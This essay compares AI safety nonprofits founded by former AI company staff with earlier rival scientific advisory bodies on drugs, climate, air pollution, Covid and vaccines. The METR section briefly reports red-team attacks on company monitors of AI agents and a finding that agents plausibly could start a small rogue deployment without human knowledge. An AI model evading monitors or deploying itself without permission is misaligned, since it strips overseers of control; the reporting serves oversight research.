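# Organisations founded by former AI company staff, compared with rival scientific advisory bodies

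## What is a shadow advisory body, and which AI organisations resemble one?

A shadow advisory body is a group of experts outside the official advisory system that offers policy makers a rival source of advice. Scientists have formed such groups for decades, on nuclear weapons, drugs, air pollution and most recently Covid-19, usually because they thought a government was getting bad advice or ignoring good advice. Since about 2022, researchers who used to work at OpenAI, Google and other AI companies (meaning the developers of the most capable models) have founded similar groups. These nonprofits test the companies' models, forecast the technology's progress or propose rules for it. Governments otherwise depend heavily on what the companies report about themselves, so it matters how much these outsiders know and whether anybody with power acts on their findings. The record of earlier scientific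 rivals is one of the few sources of evidence.

Roger Pielke Jr., an American political scientist, led a project that compared how 16 countries used scientific advice in the pandemic. His essay from that project, *Shadow Science Advice*, defines shadow advice as "formal or informal mechanisms" outside the government's own advisory processes that provide "a counter or opposition body of legitimate, authoritative and credible guidance to policy makers". This definition covers standing groups such as Britain's Independent SAGE, one-off declarations whose signatories contradicted each other, and Pielke's own project, which he counts as unofficial advice about official advice. It excludes scientists who organise to lobby for bigger research budgets.

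Taken literally, the definition covers only credible groups, but Pielke also writes that shadow advice can be "pathological", and he clearly considers some of his own examples to be so. It seems better to drop the adjectives, count any expert group that offers rival advice from outside, and assess its credibility separately.

### How official committees work and how rivals arise

An official advisory committee is a panel of experts that advises a government within a fixed remit. A minister or agency picks the members and frames the questions. Officials supply papers and sometimes unpublished data, and the members debate what the evidence supports. Their advice is guaranteed a reader inside government, but the government is usually free to reject it. In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 requires most committees to have a charter and a balanced membership, and generally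 to meet in public.

Rival bodies form when the arrangement breaks down. A government may dismiss members who then continue their work elsewhere, as the psychiatrist David Nutt did after a British home secretary sacked him as chair of the official drugs council in 2009. Members may resign in protest, as several of Nutt's colleagues did. Or outsiders may distrust the official body and start a second one, which is roughly how Independent SAGE began in 2020 alongside the UK government's Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE).

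The route matters in practice because an adviser whom a minister has just dismissed knows the confidential papers and the people, but also has a grievance that the minister's allies will keep bringing up. A distrustful outsider has no such grievance but has to work from public information.

### Loyal and disloyal opposition

The word "shadow" comes from Westminster, where the main opposition party appoints a shadow cabinet. Each member follows one minister's work, criticises it and stands ready to take over the job. Pielke preferred "shadow" to "independent" or "informal" because the opposition attacks the government's policies without denying that the government is legitimate, and both sides claim to serve the same public. This is why it is called the "loyal opposition". In his view, shadow advisers should treat official advisers the same way.

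Pielke uses "disloyal opposition" to mean trying to destroy public trust in the official advisers and their institutions. His main example is Scott Atlas of Stanford University, who associated himself with a declaration against lockdowns. Atlas's attacks on official advice made him so prominent that President Trump made him his chief pandemic adviser. Pielke calls this a sort of hostile takeover, and he blames such campaigns for a collapse of American trust in public health expertise. A reader of the essay objected that officials had caused some of that distrust by giving contradictory advice, and Pielke's evidence, a chart of falling trust, cannot show how much each cause contributed.

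Pielke also sees milder failures. Independent SAGE adopted the official committee's name, and broadcasters and at least one senior politician confused the two. It claimed to be "following the science" while campaigning for particular policies, which Pielke calls stealth advocacy. He thinks more highly of the Dutch Red Team, which openly described itself as opposition to the government's approach and withdrew from public debate when its members feared that repeating themselves would only feed unrest. Pielke argues that all shadow advisers are experts with policy preferences who have organised, so none is "unbiased". He wants them to admit this and let others evaluate what they contribute.

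We can therefore test an organisation that criticises AI companies by asking whether it disputes specific claims with evidence and says openly what it wants, or mainly tells people to stop believing the companies and the regulators. But damaging a company's standing cannot in itself count as disloyalty, because an honest outsider who shows that a company's safety report is wrong will also do that.

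### Which organisations count

In this comparison, a founder organisation is an outside organisation that former AI company staff founded or lead. It forecasts, evaluates or advises on AI, but does not build frontier models (the most capable models of their day).

The last condition excludes most of the organisations that former staff have started. Fortune (2024) reported that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, resigned in May 2024 together with Jan Leike, his co-head on a team that worked on controlling future superintelligent systems. Sutskever founded Safe Superintelligence, which intends to build safe superintelligence. Leike joined Anthropic, a direct competitor of OpenAI. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines, another AI developer. OpenAI later hired back some of its staff, and aggregoctt's *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*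 describes three of Thinking Machines' top executives leaving for OpenAI at once.

Newer companies fit the same pattern. The Decoder's *Ex-Anthropic researchers launch AI startup Mirendil to tackle scientific research* calls them "neo-labs" and reports that Mirendil's founders were negotiating to raise $175 million at a $1 billion valuation. Ineffable Intelligence, which employs several Google DeepMind veterans and also aims at superintelligence, is valued at $5 billion, according to Kahn's *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (2026). Google is a founding investor in Discovery Loop, which Jeff Dean and three other senior Google researchers launched in August 2026 (The Indian Express, *Meet Discovery Loop, AI startup launched by Google DeepMind's top researchers*, 2026).

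The people at these firms may know more about frontier models than anyone at a nonprofit. But the firms sell AI systems or hope to, so their warnings about competitors are also marketing, and policy makers would be unwise to treat them as independent second opinions.

Sequent, a new nonprofit, is a borderline case. Its founders come from Timaeus, a research group, and the alignment team of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 461*, describes its aim as techniques that would give more confidence in the safety of superintelligent systems. Sequent fails the rule as written because its founders did not come from AI companies. However, people who leave a government institute are in one respect closer to the classic rival adviser than people who leave OpenAI.

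Doing similar work does not qualify an organisation for this comparison either. Redwood Research has tested company safeguards with METR, Epoch AI has built a benchmark with METR, and Apollo Research tests models for deceptive behaviour. Each belongs in the comparison only if somebody can document that a former AI company employee founded or leads it.

### METR

METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is the oldest and largest of the three main cases. Its founder and chief executive, Beth Barnes, worked with DeepMind's chief scientist on forecasting AI progress. At OpenAI, she helped to develop safety targets and checked code-writing models for misalignment before their release. Her METR staff biography, *Beth Barnes*, presents these simply as earlier jobs.

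She joined the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a small theory group under Paul Christiano, in 2022 rather than immediately founding a rival body. ARC incubated a team called ARC Evals, according to METR's announcement of both events, which is reproduced in PulseAugur's *ARC Evals is now METR*. ARC announced the spin-out in September 2023, and the team took the name METR that December. Its founding can therefore be dated to either 2022 or 2023. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026), a reprint of a New York Times profile, gives 2023.

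METR tests what AI models can do or tend to do, and assesses the risks they pose. Its best-known product is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. METR also evaluates individual models before release, including OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in September, and writes outside reviews of Anthropic's risk reports. In 2026 it reported on two exercises inside AI companies. In the first, a METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its AI agents (models that carry out long tasks on a computer by themselves). Later, a METR employee and a Redwood employee did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities, according to *Updates*, METR's running list of publications.

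METR's Frontier Risk Report of May 2026 is the most ambitious product so far. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information about how their staff use them. METR concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation. METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a document for donors, adds that periodic assessments of a whole company look much more promising for this kind of risk than assessments of one model at release.

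Barnes had already argued for that change in an interview with 80,000 Hours. She said that testing just before public release is late, because by then the company has paid for training, someone could steal the model, and staff may already be using it. A public release, by contrast, is fairly easy to reverse as long as the company keeps the model on its own servers. She worried about the gap between the models companies hold internally and those outsiders have examined. She also acknowledged that pre-release testing could do harm if it delays a release, because outsiders would then see the model later and have to wait longer to raise the alarm.

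Barnes has written that METR did not intend to claim to have audited anything or to be providing meaningful oversight, though people sometimes take it for an auditor. An audit independently checks a company's safety claims and practices against a stated standard. METR put developing the science first. The risk reports and reviews of 2026 have probably brought it closer to an auditor's role than Barnes's disclaimer suggests.

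METR also fits the "shadow" label awkwardly, because it works partly within the official system. It belongs to a consortium under the US standards agency NIST, is a partner of the UK's AI Security Institute, and has a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office. In November 2026, METR's website listed 25 technical and 7 operations staff, not counting leadership and policy staff.

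### The AI Futures Project

Daniel Kokotajlo's exit from OpenAI looks much more like an adviser's resignation. He worked there as a governance researcher on scenario planning from 2022 until he quit in April 2024, and then called for more transparency from the leading companies. He told Fortune that of about 30 people who had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches human ability in every area), only about 16 remained. He did not think those who left had coordinated their exits. He also left without signing the company's exit contract, which later drew news coverage of its own.

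Kokotajlo now directs the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit founded within a year of his leaving OpenAI, with the original legal name Artificial Intelligence Forecasting Inc. By April 2025 it had published *AI 2027*, the scenario that made it widely known. Its staff forecast AI capabilities and chip production, maintain a quantitative model of AI progress, run tabletop exercises, and write scenarios. *AI 2040: Plan A*, another scenario, illustrates what the organisation recommends to American policy makers. This is plainly rival advice, and of the three main cases, the AI Futures Project probably comes closest to Pielke's description.

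The project is also tiny, with a team of seven. Kokotajlo is the only member whose biography includes a job at a leading AI company, and his colleagues come from forecasting, safety research and policy groups. The project's insider knowledge of such a company therefore comes from one person's experience, which ended in the spring of 2024. The rest of its output is analysis that a capable outsider could in principle have done, though this is no criticism of its quality.

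### AVERI

Miles Brundage spent seven years at OpenAI as a policy researcher and adviser on how the company should prepare for AGI. He resigned in October 2024 and published a letter. TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI* reports that the letter raised concerns about "gaps" and about the company's internal policies on AGI safety. OpenAI dissolved his team because he resigned, according to Futurism's *I’ve been unsettled by some of the shifts over the last year*. Rosie Campbell, a close colleague, left soon afterwards and cited his departure as a reason.

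On 15 January 2026 Brundage announced the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI). *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute* (Kahn, 2026) quotes him calling it a think tank. AVERI works on standards for audits of AI companies and on policies that would make the companies accept them, and it leaves the auditing itself to accounting and testing firms or to startups. Brundage complains that nobody forces the companies to work with outside experts, so "they kind of write their own rules". This complaint, which is about the arrangement more than anyone's honesty, is loyal opposition by Pielke's standard.

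A paper by Brundage and more than 30 co-authors, published with the launch, sets out four "AI Assurance Levels". Level 1 means some outside testing with limited access, roughly what companies already commission. Level 4 would give "treaty grade" assurance, strong enough for governments to rely on in an international agreement. Brundage expects large customers, insurers and investors, as well as regulators, to push for audits.

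The obvious difficulty is finding auditors, who need both technical and governance knowledge. Few people have both, and the companies under audit can outbid everyone else for those who do. Brundage proposes building mixed teams from audit firms, cybersecurity testers, safety nonprofits and universities. This may work, but it doesn't address the pay gap. When AVERI launched, it was raising money and aimed to employ 14 staff over two years.

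### DAIR and Sampura Research

All three of these founders came from OpenAI, and their organisations focus mainly on what more powerful systems might do. Timnit Gebru, by contrast, co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020, when she left in a dispute over a paper about the risks of large language models. She says that Google fired her, while Google maintained that it had accepted her resignation. Of these cases, her departure most resembles a minister sacking an adviser. A year later she founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which studies harms that AI is already doing, for instance to the low-paid workers who label its training data.

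DAIR belongs to a camp that, according to NDTV Profit, believes AI systems already exploit workers, entrench bias and concentrate power, and sees talk of existential risk as a distraction. So a policy maker who asks researchers who left AI companies what to worry about will get conflicting answers, much as governments did from rival groups of epidemiologists in 2020. But the same article reports that the camps have begun to find common ground in their frustration with the speed of development.

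Sampura Research is the newest of the group. Rishub Jain, who worked on the protein-folding project AlphaFold before joining DeepMind's safety team in 2023, left the company in May 2026 and started Sampura with Joshua Jacob, another former Google employee. Jain had joined a union drive and, with colleagues, warned about military uses of AI, but his reason for starting Sampura seems to have been scientific. In 2024 he and other DeepMind researchers found that humans and AI together spotted flaws in model behaviour better than AI alone. The advantage was modest and some of his colleagues lost interest, but he carried on in his spare time, partly with his own money.

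Sampura plans to build a "judge", a system that checks another model's behaviour and calls in a human when its AI component is unsure. It also plans to publish a leaderboard comparing the system with AI-only and human-only judges. Sarah Myers West of the AI Now Institute, a policy research centre, doubts the value of general benchmarks like this. She wants AI tests to be as specific as drug regulation, in which regulators judge a drug for a given illness, dose and patient. When the article appeared in August 2026, Sampura consisted of little more than its founders, and Jacob had not yet joined. Sampura meets the rule for inclusion because it evaluates methods of oversight. So far it has played almost no role in advising policy makers, and its most likely audience is the companies.

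| Organisation | Function | How the founder left |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Evaluation of models and of risks inside companies | Beth Barnes, earlier at OpenAI, joined the Alignment Research Center in 2022 and built the team there |
| AI Futures Project | Forecasting, scenarios and policy recommendations | Daniel Kokotajlo quit OpenAI in April 2024 and called publicly for more transparency |
| AVERI | Audit standards and policy, no audits of its own | Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI in October 2024 with a public letter |
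| DAIR | Research on present harms | Timnit Gebru left Google in December 2020; she says it fired her, Google says she resigned |
| Sampura Research | Methods for human and AI oversight of models | Rishub Jain left Google DeepMind in May 2026 to pursue research his colleagues had doubted |

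## What did earlier rival advisory bodies achieve?

Most organisations founded by former AI company staff are too young to show what outside experts can achieve. Scientists who fell out with governments over drugs, climate, air pollution and vaccines have a longer record. They almost never changed the mind of the government that had rejected their advice, but some groups had more success with a later government, or with states, schools and local officials who could make their own decisions.

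For each group we need to know who trusted it, what evidence it used, who funded it and what changed as a result of its advice. The last is the hardest to establish, because policy often moves towards a group's advice for unrelated reasons. Uptake here means a change in a decision, rule or practice that somebody can show the advice contributed to, so headlines and praise don't count.

### David Nutt's drugs committee

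Alan Johnson, the British home secretary, dismissed Nutt on 30 October 2009. Nutt had given a lecture comparing the harms of illegal drugs with those of alcohol and tobacco, and had criticised the government for moving cannabis into a stricter legal class against his council's advice. Johnson argued that nobody could be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy.

In January 2010 Nutt launched the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs, and former members of the official council joined him. Toby Jackson, a hedge fund manager, provided the initial money. The committee later became the charity Drug Science, which has taken grants from medical cannabis companies. The grants are awkward for a body that argues for wider medical use of cannabis, even if they came without conditions.

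The committee's best-known work appeared in *The Lancet* in November 2010. Its members and two invited specialists scored 20 drugs on 16 kinds of harm, nine to the user and seven to other people. They weighted each kind of harm and added up the results on a scale of 0 to 100. Alcohol scored highest at 72, ahead of heroin at 55 and crack cocaine at 54. Cannabis scored 20 and ecstasy 9.

None of this required confidential papers, but the weights were the group's own judgement of how much a death matters compared with, for instance, a crime or a broken family. Jonathan Caulkins, Peter Reuter and a colleague objected in the journal *Addiction* in 2011 that a single ranking of harm is a poor guide to how the law should treat a drug, partly because the law itself affects those harms. Scientists and journalists still took the ranking seriously, and it made Nutt much better known than he had been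 as an official adviser.

British drug law hardly changed, with cannabis staying in class B and ecstasy in class A. Official status might not have helped, since in 2023 the government banned possession of nitrous oxide for its effects against the official council's advice.

In November 2018 the government allowed specialists to prescribe cannabis products, which Nutt had long wanted. The decision came after the families of two boys with severe epilepsy campaigned publicly and the chief medical adviser reviewed the evidence. Nutt's committee may have helped to make the idea respectable, but the timing suggests that the families' campaign prompted the change.

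Scientists protested against the dismissal. In response, the government published principles in March 2010 under which advisers would have academic freedom and ministers should explain publicly why they reject advice. These principles were the clearest consequence of the affair, but the committee deserves little of the credit because it was only two months old.

### Australia's Climate Council

Australia's Climate Commission was an official body that explained climate science to the public. Tony Abbott's government abolished it on 19 September 2013, a day after taking office, and said this would save up to A$1.6 million a year. Chief commissioner Tim Flannery and his colleagues relaunched it as the Climate Council within a week and asked the public for donations. They raised about A$1 million in just over a week, mostly in small sums.

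The commissioners lost little access to evidence in the move, because they had worked from published research as officials and continued to do so. They also kept much of their audience, since the commission's job had been to talk to the public. In this respect the Climate Council was an unusually easy case. The government took away the commission's budget and official title, and donors replaced the budget. However, the donors already trusted the commissioners, so their donations are little evidence of whether anybody else did.

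Abbott's government took no notice and repealed the carbon price in July 2014. A Labor government legislated a 43% cut in emissions by 2030 after winning the 2022 election. In September 2025 it chose a cut of 62–70% by 2035, on the advice of the Climate Change Authority, a different official body that had survived Abbott's government. The Climate Council had called for a 75% cut by 2030 and net zero by 2035.

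Policy therefore moved towards the council's position but stopped well short of its figures. Fires, floods and the many independent candidates who campaigned on climate influenced the voters who changed the government. The council's nine years of reports and media work may have influenced them too, but nobody can separate its effect from the others.

### The fine-particle panel

The Independent Particulate Matter Review Panel has the best claim to have influenced a national rule. It dealt with fine particles, which are less than 2.5 micrometres across and get deep into the lungs. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) limits their average concentration in the air over a year, and in 2018 the limit was 12 micrograms per cubic metre.

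The EPA has a standing committee of seven scientists to review such limits, and a larger panel of specialists in particle pollution used to help it. The agency disbanded that panel in October 2018. In April 2019 the committee wrote that it lacked some of the necessary expertise and asked the agency to restore the panel or appoint a similar one, but the EPA declined.

Twenty of the panel's former members met near Washington in October 2019. One of them, Christopher Frey, chaired the group. He had led the EPA's standing committee from 2012 to 2015. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, hosted the meeting, and the members worked without pay. They followed the official procedure closely, reviewing the EPA's public draft assessment and hearing public comments. On 22 October they told the agency that the limit did not protect public health and recommended an annual standard between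 8 and 10.

On 7 December 2020, the EPA kept the limit at 12. The next administration began reconsidering the limit in June 2021, and on 7 February 2024 the agency lowered it to 9, the middle of the range the panel had recommended.

The independent panel probably had some influence on this outcome. Frey had joined the EPA in 2021, and Lianne Sheppard, another member of the panel, chaired the new official committee, whose majority also recommended 8 to 10. But EPA staff had concluded before the 2020 decision that the evidence could reasonably call the old limit into question, and an administration that wanted cleaner air could have used their work to reach a similar number. The panel supplied a detailed argument, and several of its members later made that argument officially. None of the other groups achieved as much with a national government, but this doesn't prove that the limit would have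 stayed at 12 without the panel.

This success could also be reversed. Industry groups and Republican-led states sued over the new limit of 9, and in November 2025 the EPA, again under President Trump, joined them in asking a federal appeals court to strike it down. The limit was still in force at the time.

### Independent SAGE

Sir David King, a former chief scientific adviser to the UK government, started Independent SAGE when the official committee's membership was still secret. It also had a freedom that the official advisers lacked. SAGE's experts answered the questions ministers put to them, as Michie, Ball and colleagues (2022), in *Lessons from the UK’s handling of Covid-19*, explain. Early in March 2020 the official modellers did not model a lockdown, apparently because they thought ministers were not considering one. An outside group could decide for itself what to ask. (Susan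 Michie belonged to both groups, so she is hardly a neutral witness, but one of the official modellers gave a similar account.)

Independent SAGE worked from public data and published research. Its website says that its scientists were unpaid and that any models it used came mostly from SAGE's own modelling subgroup. Many members had ties to the official body. Clarke found in *Covid-19's rebel scientists*, a BMJ feature of October 2021, that six of the seven people in the group's behavioural team also sat on the equivalent official subgroup. The group mainly disagreed with ministers, and Christina Pagel, a member, told Clarke that it very rarely disagreed with SAGE.

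The Citizens, an activist group founded by the journalist Carole Cadwalladr, ran Independent SAGE's broadcasts and social media. It raised about £40,000 for the scientists from 1,600 donors. Its own backers included Luminate, eBay founder Pierre Omidyar's investment company, which gave $450,000. The Citizens and the scientists both maintain that it had no say over the advice, but its conduct still affected the scientists' reputation. It once posted a doctored video suggesting that the prime minister and his two chief advisers had nothing to say about the pandemic, and took it down after complaints.

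The group attracted plenty of attention, with more than 85,000 media citations by October 2021. Before it ended most of its work in December 2023, it had produced 62 reports and 139 live briefings. Trade unions took its advice, and The Citizens counted Nicola Sturgeon, then Scotland's first minister, among those who trusted it. But the *Daily Mail* called it a "left wing cabal" a day after it was formed, according to *Normal Island*, a study of British public health debate. Trust in the group seems to have depended a good deal on what people already thought of the government.

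#### Did it open up SAGE?

The government named most of SAGE's members on 4 May 2020, the day Independent SAGE first met. *Former chief scientist David King says the government seems to be listening*, published by Research Professional News that month, reported King's argument that his group was making the government more open. The timing fits his claim, but the government may have been responding to an earlier promise and existing pressure. New Statesman (2020) had reported in late April that Sir Patrick Vallance, the chief scientific adviser, had promised that SAGE would shortly name the members who agreed to be named and then release its papers. By then newspapers had revealed that Dominic Cummings, the prime minister's political adviser, attended SAGE's meetings, and the government was under widespread pressure.

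King's plans may have added to that pressure, but Deenan Pillay, who later chaired Independent SAGE, told Clarke that he wouldn't claim it had influenced the date. Vallance has since admitted that SAGE should have published its papers sooner. He either changed his view of the secrecy or had disliked it all along, but we can't conclude from his admission that a rival body persuaded him.

#### Confusion and advocacy

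Independent SAGE's name caused confusion. On 22 May 2020 Angela Rayner, Labour's deputy leader, attributed the group's advice on schools to the official SAGE. Ian Boyd, a member of SAGE, told Clarke that Independent SAGE's organisers had used the name to create unnecessary friction. Its members have since acknowledged the risk of confusion but kept the name.

The charge that the group presented advocacy as science is more serious. King had promised "robust, unbiased advice", and the group's slogan was "following the science". But the members wanted the government to suppress the virus as far as possible, and from June 2020 they supported eliminating it, a policy known as zero Covid. In the week of the launch, Melanie Smallman, who had worked for two departmental chief scientific advisers, warned that in the pursuit of independence "political issues get disguised as technical matters".

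Her example involved King, who was then chief scientific adviser. In 2007 an independent scientific group advised the government to control tuberculosis in cattle by testing and restricting movement rather than culling badgers. King convened other experts, who recommended culling in the worst areas. Smallman argues that neither panel was purer. They valued the same evidence differently because the first had considered all the options, while King's experts looked only at the effect of culling.

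In their own account of the first year, the members largely accept this view of expertise. They say they deliberately chose to act as advocates for an issue. They also reject a strict line between science and politics, and defend acting on sufficient evidence before it is conclusive. This position is reasonable for scientists in an emergency, but it is hard to reconcile with King's promise and the slogan, and a viewer of the weekly briefings could easily have missed it. The members now wish they had stated their aims more often, for instance by saying that they proposed a measure in order to keep schools open. That would have partly answered Pielke, who objected to the concealment and not to the advocacy.

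The group's treatment of dissent seems harder to excuse. Allyson Pollock, a professor of public health and a founding member, thought the evidence too weak to support compulsory masks or mass testing. She asked to add a note of dissent to the group's reports, as some official bodies allow, but her colleagues refused. Pillay wrote in an email that publishing minority views would "significantly reduce our impact", and in September 2020 the group did not renew Pollock's membership. The group later said, correctly, that industries have exploited uncertainty to delay health measures. But Costello, another member, had told *The Times* that the group would bring different viewpoints together. Because the reports left out the disagreement, a government could not have learned from them how strongly experts agreed.

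Critics also cite a July 2021 letter in *The Lancet* in which members and other scientists called the end of restrictions in England a dangerous experiment. They highlighted the health secretary's remark that daily cases could reach 100,000. Daily cases peaked at around 45,000. This is weaker evidence of alarmism than it looks, because the figure was the minister's and he said only that cases could get that high. The group also argues that people stayed more cautious than the rules required, but the same defence could be made for almost any warning that failed to come true.

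#### What changed

The members describe their influence over the government in London as at best indirect, and say that they did better with the devolved administrations and local government. Zero Covid got a hearing in Scotland but never in London. Pagel told Clarke that the people who took up the group's recommendations tended to be "the ones without that much power". In May 2020 the group advised schools to wait another two weeks before reopening, and the members report that many schools used the advice to justify a delay. If so, people who had a decision to make acted on it, but the members are the only source for this, and teachers' unions were also pushing for a delay.

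James Wilsdon, who studies research policy and co-wrote the article with Michie, suggested to Clarke that the group may have shifted the debate towards stricter measures. This is possible but very hard to test. When the official committee called for a short lockdown in September 2020, ministers waited weeks to act, so they were not readily following scientific opinion, official or unofficial.

Watterson (2021), who is outside the group, praises its reports as valuable syntheses and objects to the word "rebels" in a letter to the BMJ, *Independent SAGE can be judged on its successes*. The members seem proudest of their dialogue with the public. Greenhalgh, Costello and colleagues (2024) recommend regular briefings, input from several disciplines and proper support for communications in *Independent SAGE as an example of effective public dialogue on scientific research*. They also call for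 research into how informal advisory groups should work in a crisis, acknowledging that there is still little evidence for their methods.

### The Dutch Red Team

The Dutch Red Team had much the same complaint as Independent SAGE but handled it differently. It began with a letter from four experts on 22 July 2020. One member told the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of the Dutch parliament, that by September the team had 12 members and a private online community of about 250 people who challenged their ideas. The founder Amrish Baidjoe said at the outset he did not want to undermine official information. Several members also sat on a government group reviewing the strategy, and they went public because infections were rising and they felt the review would take too long, according to DutchNews.nl's *Alternative voices* (2020).

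The cabinet was trying to keep infections at a level hospitals could manage, but the Red Team wanted it to drive them down and keep them down. In its advice of 22 October 2020, summarised by the Dutch health ministry (VWS) in *Advies Red Team* (2020), the group argued that hospital figures lag two to four weeks behind infections, so a government that waits for hospitals to fill responds weeks late.

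Officials doubted the Red Team's members. VWS's *toelichting op adviezen Red Team*, a briefing for the minister, describes them as people who had met by chance on Twitter. It counts two epidemiologists and a health economist, and describes most of the others as number-crunchers with no earlier work in public health. Baidjoe, a Red Team member, had years of experience with outbreaks abroad but was not a famous professor, and he thought Dutch politicians gave too much weight to fame.

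The Tweede Kamer's *Verslag van een openbaar verhoor* (2026) records Baidjoe's evidence, given under oath to a parliamentary inquiry in June 2026, about the Red Team's contact with the official Outbreak Management Team. The Red Team wrote to the official team in August 2020, offering to play a complementary role, and its representatives eventually spoke to the chair, Jaap van Dissel. Baidjoe missed the call, but by his second-hand account van Dissel thanked them and suggested that they keep giving their views in public. Yet the inquiry has found complaints from the official side that the group relied too heavily on the press for a useful discussion.

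Ministers were friendlier to the Red Team, but its advice had little more effect on them. Baidjoe recalled meeting the health minister, Hugo de Jonge, who mainly wanted to know how Dutch death rates compared with those of other countries. Mark Rutte, the prime minister, publicly described the Red Team as a group that kept the government sharp. Baidjoe took this as a way of showing that the cabinet listened to its critics. He also thought politicians had started to pick the parts of the advice that suited them.

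On 4 February 2021 the Red Team announced that it would stop issuing advice for the time being. The cabinet had heard the case for suppression and chosen a different policy, for which it was accountable to parliament. Repeating the case further would become "nagging, whining or activism", in Pielke's translation. The group dissolved later that year. Its farewell, C19RedTeam's *Afscheid*, argues that the remaining choices were political, above all whether it was lawful and ethical to let the virus circulate, and that the group should have no part in that discussion.

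This restraint is admirable, but the group dissolved as infections were rising again, and the members themselves said that there hardly seemed a worse moment to leave. Independent SAGE continued its briefings for two more years, giving the public a regular source of information that the Red Team no longer offered. The Red Team was also somewhat less modest than Pielke's comparison implies. In their farewell, the members claimed that their advice was "one hundred percent" independent because they had no research grants to win and no financial interest in the crisis, but they also had a firm policy preference.

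Baidjoe told the inquiry that officials adopted some measures the Red Team had recommended, but that he couldn't tell whether they had got the ideas from the group or worked them out for themselves.

### Vaccine advice after June 2025

The Advisory Committee on Immunization Practices (ACIP) advises the US government on who should get which vaccines. Once the government adopts its recommendations, federal law requires most private insurers to cover the vaccines. Many states had also tied their own rules on pharmacists or school entry to the committee's list. On 9 June 2025, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, dismissed all 17 members, and he then chose replacements, several of them critics of Covid vaccines. Officials in those states had to consider both whether the new committee's advice was scientifically sound and what to do about rules that depended on it.

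Two outside groups offered a substitute. The American Academy of Pediatrics had published its own childhood vaccine schedule for decades, and it usually matched the official one. In August 2025 the academy broke with the government by recommending a Covid vaccine for all children aged 6 to 23 months. The Vaccine Integrity Project, a new group at the University of Minnesota, reviewed the published research to give medical societies a basis for their guidance. Its first funding came from a foundation set up by the Walmart heir Christy Walton. The academy pays for its work from members' dues and other income, and Kennedy has attacked it for accepting money from vaccine makers.

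Uptake was fast:

- **States.** California, Oregon, Washington and Hawaii formed the West Coast Health Alliance and in September 2025 issued joint recommendations in line with those of the medical societies. New York, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Massachusetts and other north-eastern states formed a second alliance. California also passed a law that fixes its vaccine rules to ACIP's list as it stood on 1 January 2025. State health officials may update the list, and the law names the paediatricians' academy among the bodies whose guidance they can consider.
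- **Medical societies.** The national societies of family doctors, obstetricians and infectious disease specialists issued or endorsed similar advice. In January 2026 the government cut the number of diseases against which it recommends vaccinating every child from 17 to 11. The academy kept its longer schedule, and a dozen other organisations endorsed it.
- **Insurers.** AHIP, the main trade association of health insurers, promised in September 2025 that its members would go on covering every vaccine that ACIP had recommended as of 1 September 2025. The promise runs only to the end of 2026.

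The insurers tied their promise to the old official list, not to anything the rival bodies had written, so it shows that they distrusted the new committee or wanted stability. The alliances consist of state governments, so they are better understood as users of the rival bodies' advice than as advisers themselves. California's law comes closest to demonstrated influence, because legislators named the academy in it.

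The academy and other societies also sued Kennedy. In March 2026 a federal judge in Massachusetts provisionally blocked the shortened schedule and most of the new appointments to ACIP, finding that the department had probably broken the law on how such decisions are made. A court can enforce proper procedure without deciding whose vaccine advice is better.

Most of the states that turned to the medical societies have Democratic governors, while Florida's surgeon general announced in September 2025 that he wanted to end all vaccine requirements for schools. The rival advice replaced the official advice where politicians already distrusted the Trump administration, but it's much less clear that it persuaded anyone else.

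### Who acted on the advice

| Body | The government that rejected the advice | A later government | Other authorities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nutt's drugs committee | No change in the class of cannabis or ecstasy | Medical cannabis in 2018, mainly after families campaigned | Little sign of uptake |
| Climate Council | Repealed the carbon price | Stronger targets, on official advice and below the council's figures | Not established |
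| Fine-particle panel | Kept the limit at 12 in 2020 | Lowered it to 9 in 2024; the EPA has since asked a court to undo this | Not needed for a national limit |
| Independent SAGE | Named SAGE's members, as it had already promised | Not established | Some schools, local officials and devolved governments, by the members' account |
| Dutch Red Team | Meetings and compliments | Not established | Not established |
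| Vaccine advisers | Shortened the childhood schedule | None yet | Many states, medical societies and California's legislature |

The successful bodies advised authorities that were free to decide and had some use for the advice. American states can set many of their own vaccine rules, and they needed a list quickly. British headteachers had to decide whether to open their schools on 1 June. Nutt's committee had no comparable authority to advise, because only the national government can reclassify a drug. Scientific quality does not explain the pattern very well. The fine-particle panel was exceptionally expert, yet the EPA ignored it until the president had been voted out.

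Advice was also easier to adopt when it matched the form officials already used. The panel gave the EPA a number in the agency's own units, reached by a procedure the agency recognised. The academy's schedule could replace the official one almost line by line. By contrast, adopting zero Covid or the Red Team's suppression strategy would have required a cabinet to abandon its main policy in the middle of a crisis. Such advice may be right, but ministers can't accept it without admitting that they were wrong.

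Advice sometimes reaches government more effectively through people than through reports. Frey and Sheppard took the panel's view of the evidence with them when they moved into official roles. Bad advice can get in the same way. Martin Kulldorff co-wrote the Great Barrington Declaration, the 2020 statement against lockdowns, and Kennedy appointed him to ACIP in 2025. Such appointments show that a rival body suits the new government, but they don't establish whether its science was sound.

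Money seems to have mattered less than one might expect. The fine-particle panel needed volunteers and a place to meet. Independent SAGE reached a national audience with modest crowdfunding and volunteer work by its members. Funding determined how long a group could last and gave critics something to attack. But the well-funded Climate Council has no clearer record of getting its advice adopted than the unpaid panel.

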